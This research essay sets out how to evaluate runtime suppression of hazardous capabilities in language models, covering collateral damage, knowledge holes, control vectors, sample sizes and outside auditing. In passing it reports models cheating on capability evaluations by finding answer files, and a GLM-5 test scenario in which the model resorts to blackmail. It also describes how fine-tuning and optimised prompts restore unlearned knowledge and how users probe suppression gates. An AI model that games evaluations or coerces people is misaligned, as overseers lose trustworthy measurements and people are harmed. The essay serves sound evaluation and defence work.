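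Multi-step tasks are necessary because an agent can retry, look things up and check its own work. If the suppressed capability is LLM development, the evaluator could give the model a broken training run to repair, with a fixed limit on time and computation. For hazardous biology, the evaluator could substitute a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar planning, although a suppressor aimed narrowly at the hazard might not affect it. The evaluator should score each step as well as the final result, since suppression may only slow the model down.

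Evaluators also have to read the records of these attempts, because a model may succeed by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. If a model found the answer file instead of repairing the training run, suppression would look weaker than it is.

### Grading adjacent skills by distance

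A single score for harmless knowledge doesn't show how far the damage spreads. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, plot it as a curve:

R(x) = E[U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)]

Here θ is the original model, θ′ is the altered one, and U is a model's accuracy on questions about a concept c′. The average covers all concepts at distance x from the target. For runtime suppression, θ and θ′ would have the same weights, with the suppressor off for θ and on for θ′.

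To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues reduced WMDP's biology questions to 584 topics and ranked the Wikipedia articles most similar to each. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, which produced 352,961 different questions, with about 2,600 to 2,750 at each step in the ranking.

In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most near the target, and for most of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods with MMLU had found only minimal harm. The curves of accuracy against distance were nearly identical on three other models, which suggests that their shape depends mostly on the method. If this also holds for steering, a developer could learn something about a suppressor's side effects from a smaller model, but nobody appears to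 have tested this.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the models lost much more accuracy on WMDP's own questions than on Wikipedia questions about the closest topics. They conclude that unlearning affects the exact test items more than the subject, which seems too strong. RMU, for example, trains on research papers instead of the test questions, and Li and colleagues found similar results on WMDP's public questions and the ones they withheld. The difference may instead arise because the Wikipedia questions cover more familiar facts. Specialists could settle this by writing new questions of similar difficulty on the same topics.

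Similarity between texts is also a rough measure of distance between skills. The closest article to the one on the herbicide Agent Orange is about a music album of the same name, and the seventh closest is about the colour orange. A developer suppressing virology would do better to ask biologists to rank other fields by their closeness to it, perhaps with vaccine design nearest, then immunology, general microbiology and ecology. The ranking should be fixed before the developer sees any results.

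### Searching for knowledge holes

Even a graded test covers only the topics its designers chose. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not after. They call these losses knowledge holes and exclude any question that the forgotten material would answer.

RMU's side effects began close to the target. In one test, a language model wrote questions based on keywords from 200 biology texts, and 105 questions remained after filtering. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning, the average score fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers received the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the unlearned model could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.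 Its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

Ko and colleagues then trained a separate model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. On the final 75 questions for RMU, 98.7% of the answers received the lowest grade. This result, the headline figure in their abstract, shows that such failures exist and that a search can find them. It is not a failure rate for ordinary use, because they kept only questions that had already produced the worst possible result. The 45.7% figure is better evidence of how common failures are near the target, since nobody chose those 105 questions to make the model fail. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

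A developer could run the same search against a model with the suppressor forced on. The developer should then write new questions on the topics the search found and test the model on them with the suppressor on and off, to estimate how common the failures are. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images, where a knowledge hole can depend on a particular combination of image and question.

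Repairing these failures is harder than finding them. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the questions it had failed. One version of this training restored its answers to questions near the target, but also brought back harmful answers to 10% of the forget set, and a new search still found many failures. Another version left fewer new failures but brought back harmful answers to 90% of the forget set. They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning three times. The share of nearby questions whose answers got the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. A developer who adjusts a steering vector in response to each failure should therefore repeat all the tests, including the search, after every adjustment.

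### General ability, safety and reasoning

To measure general ability, *SoK* recommends the tests that developers already run before releasing a model, because the measures of usefulness in unlearning benchmarks may not reflect real use. These tests should include long tasks, where a gate has many chances to open by mistake.

Safety tests should include harmful requests outside the target subject, both with and without jailbreaks, because Goyal and Daumé found that behaviour steering did most of its harm under jailbreaks. The 17 datasets that Siu and colleagues assembled would also cover traits such as bias and sycophancy. Within the target subject, evaluators should record refusals separately from wrong answers, in case steering weakens refusals more than it weakens knowledge.

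Broken reasoning is easy to miss when the score only records whether the model produced the forbidden answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models whose scores suggest almost perfect forgetting even though their answers are incomprehensible. Hu and colleagues check for this with perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the original model. On harmless questions in the WMDP experiment, the perplexity of the answers rose from 1.4 to 108 after gradient ascent, and one unlearned model scattered meaningless symbols through its answers.

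Perplexity detects gibberish but not fluent mistakes. Evaluators should also count how often the model reverses its answer, restarts, repeats itself or runs out of space, and check the model's conclusions on problems with known solutions. Graders should not know whether the suppressor was on. Anthropic reported reasoning failures in its early prototypes, which suggests that developers should track these signs from the start.

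### Controls

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a control vector unrelated to the target, because a fall in virology scores may come from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. A recent experiment on behaviour suggests that some control vectors themselves have large effects.

Anthropic had used steering to make its models less aware that they were in a test, to see whether they would then misbehave more. AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated the method on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a fictional scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. One control was a vector made from two sentences that differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf. According to an AI-generated news report, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much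 as one designed to suppress test awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" prevented it, and the model then often stated that it was in a test.

Other controls have had weaker effects. Anthropic, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that random vectors changed its model's behaviour substantially less than its most effective vector did. In a discussion of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a reader described a quick replication in which a random vector moved six personality scores by at most 5 points, compared with up to 16 for the vector under study.

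These results may be compatible. A random vector points in a direction that the model may rarely use, while the difference between the model's activations on two real sentences lies along directions in which they normally vary. Random vectors test whether any change of that size would have the same effect, and vectors from unrelated sentences test whether any meaningful change would. A developer needs both kinds of control, and several of each because any one may be unusually strong or weak. If a virology vector were no different from 19 unrelated vectors, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of lowering virology scores the most. All the vectors should change the activations by the same amount, at the same layers and tokens.

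Three further comparisons would show whether suppression is worth using:

- **A prompt alone:** The developer tells the model not to use its knowledge of the target subject. If this lowers the target score as much and does less damage, the steering vector or adapter adds nothing.
- **A weaker model:** The developer compares the suppressed model with the fallback model at a similar target score. Suppose both score 40% on virology, but the suppressed model scores 78% on microbiology and the fallback scores 70%. Suppression then preserves more of the adjacent skill.
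- **A data-filtered model:** This shows how a model performs when it has had little chance to learn the subject.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that retraining a large modern model without the forgotten data is too expensive to be a routine comparison. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues have published their filtered models along with an unfiltered one, so a developer could build a suppressor for the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. This would test the method on a small scale before anyone relied on it in a larger model.

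### How many questions a test needs

Collateral damage of a few percentage points could affect many users, but most subject tests are too small to detect it. Suppose suppression lowers accuracy on microbiology from 80% to 78%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no change. If the suppressed and unsuppressed models answer different sets of questions, each needs

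n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22] / 0.02² ≈ 6,500

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Giving both models the same questions reduces this number considerably, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 6% of the questions, with suppression losing 4% and gaining 2%. The requirement is then

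n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,200

If the two models differed on 12% of questions, the number would be about 2,300. The developer can estimate this share in a small trial. Sampling also makes a model's answers vary between runs, so the trial should include two runs with the suppressor off.

A test of 100 to 200 questions cannot reliably show a fall of 2 percentage points in accuracy. Suppose suppression changes 12 of 200 answers (6%), making 8 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur 39% of the time. Even a result of 6 losses and 6 gains would be compatible with a fall of about 3 points. "No significant difference" on a small test is therefore poor evidence that suppression is harmless. Developers should report the range of losses that the data allow and decide beforehand how large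 a loss they would accept, as Ding and colleagues do when they test steered behaviours against fixed thresholds.

Testing many subjects makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent subjects and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Reducing the risk for each subject to 0.25% lowers the overall chance to about 5%, but it raises the number of paired questions needed per subject from about 1,200 to about 2,200.

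These calculations also assume that the answers to different questions are independent. RippleBench has five questions per article, and a model that has lost its knowledge of one topic may fail all five. If answers within an article have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1.8 times as many questions. Writing one question on each of many topics is better than writing many questions on a few.

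### Recovery at stated budgets

A claim that suppression resists fine-tuning means little unless it states how much fine-tuning the tester tried. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP biology to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on only five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. The largest attacks that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried took about 17 hours each on two Nvidia H200 processors. A useful test would include separate fine-tuning runs on a handful of examples, about half a million tokens and several hundred million tokens, and report the computing time for each.

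Evaluators also need to vary the type of text they fine-tune on. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on three types. After unlearning by gradient ascent on WMDP, the overlap with the original model's answers to hazardous questions was 0.12. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.15 with meaningless placeholder Latin, 0.17 with general college biology, and 0.31 with text loosely related to the target. The placeholder text is a useful control because it can't teach the model any new biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models unchanged.

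Training a model on some of a benchmark's questions can help it answer the others. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about invented authors left out of the training, so the benchmark must contain patterns that help a model guess.

An optimised prompt may have a similar effect. They estimate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers behind one reported attack's score of 55%. The string could therefore contain the answers, although the estimate doesn't prove that it does. To test the idea, they optimised a string on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B that had memorised the WMDP answers. The string raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

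Feng and colleagues want evaluators to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. The filtered model used for comparison should therefore get the same prompts as the suppressed model, as well as the same training. The evaluator should test the suppressed model both with the suppressor on during fine-tuning and with it turned on only afterward.

### Who can check a hidden intervention

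Outsiders have little chance of measuring a hidden suppressor without the developer's help. If a gate opens on 1% of the questions in a broad test and lowers accuracy on them by 30 points, the overall score falls by only 0.3 points. Even if an evaluator could switch the suppressor off and compare the model's answers with and without it, detecting that drop would take about 52,000 questions, assuming the paired answers differ on 6% of them. An evaluator who knew the target subject would need far fewer questions, but the developer may not have disclosed the subject.

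The developer can run every test in the design, and should publish the results with the suppressor off, gated, and forced on. It should also report how often the gate opens, how many of those requests were harmless, and which version of the safeguard was tested. The developer still chooses the questions and has a commercial interest in finding little damage.

Outside evaluators could correct for that if they could change the suppression setting themselves. AISI's team could test control vectors on GLM-5 because its weights are public. For a private model, the developer would have to provide access to all three settings and a log of when the gate opened. The evaluators should write their own questions and keep them secret so that the developer can't tune the gate to them. They should also send some of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts to check that the public product matches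 the version they were given.

Notifying users about suppression could reveal damage in fields that evaluators did not think to test. Anthropic objects that notices help people probe the gate. That is a good argument against telling users immediately which request triggered it. The argument is much weaker against announcing that a safeguard exists, naming the subject it covers and publishing its measured side effects, because evaders could not use that information to learn whether a particular wording worked.

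A developer could also notify affected customers after a delay, for example with a monthly count of suppressed requests. This would give an evader less useful feedback while still allowing a legitimate laboratory to complain. But the laboratory might already have relied on a bad answer, and an evader with many accounts could still learn something from the totals. A monthly count would also come too late for researchers who publish benchmark results. The developer could instead tell them after a benchmark run whether suppression was active at any point. To limit probing, it could offer this only for large sets of questions registered in advance.
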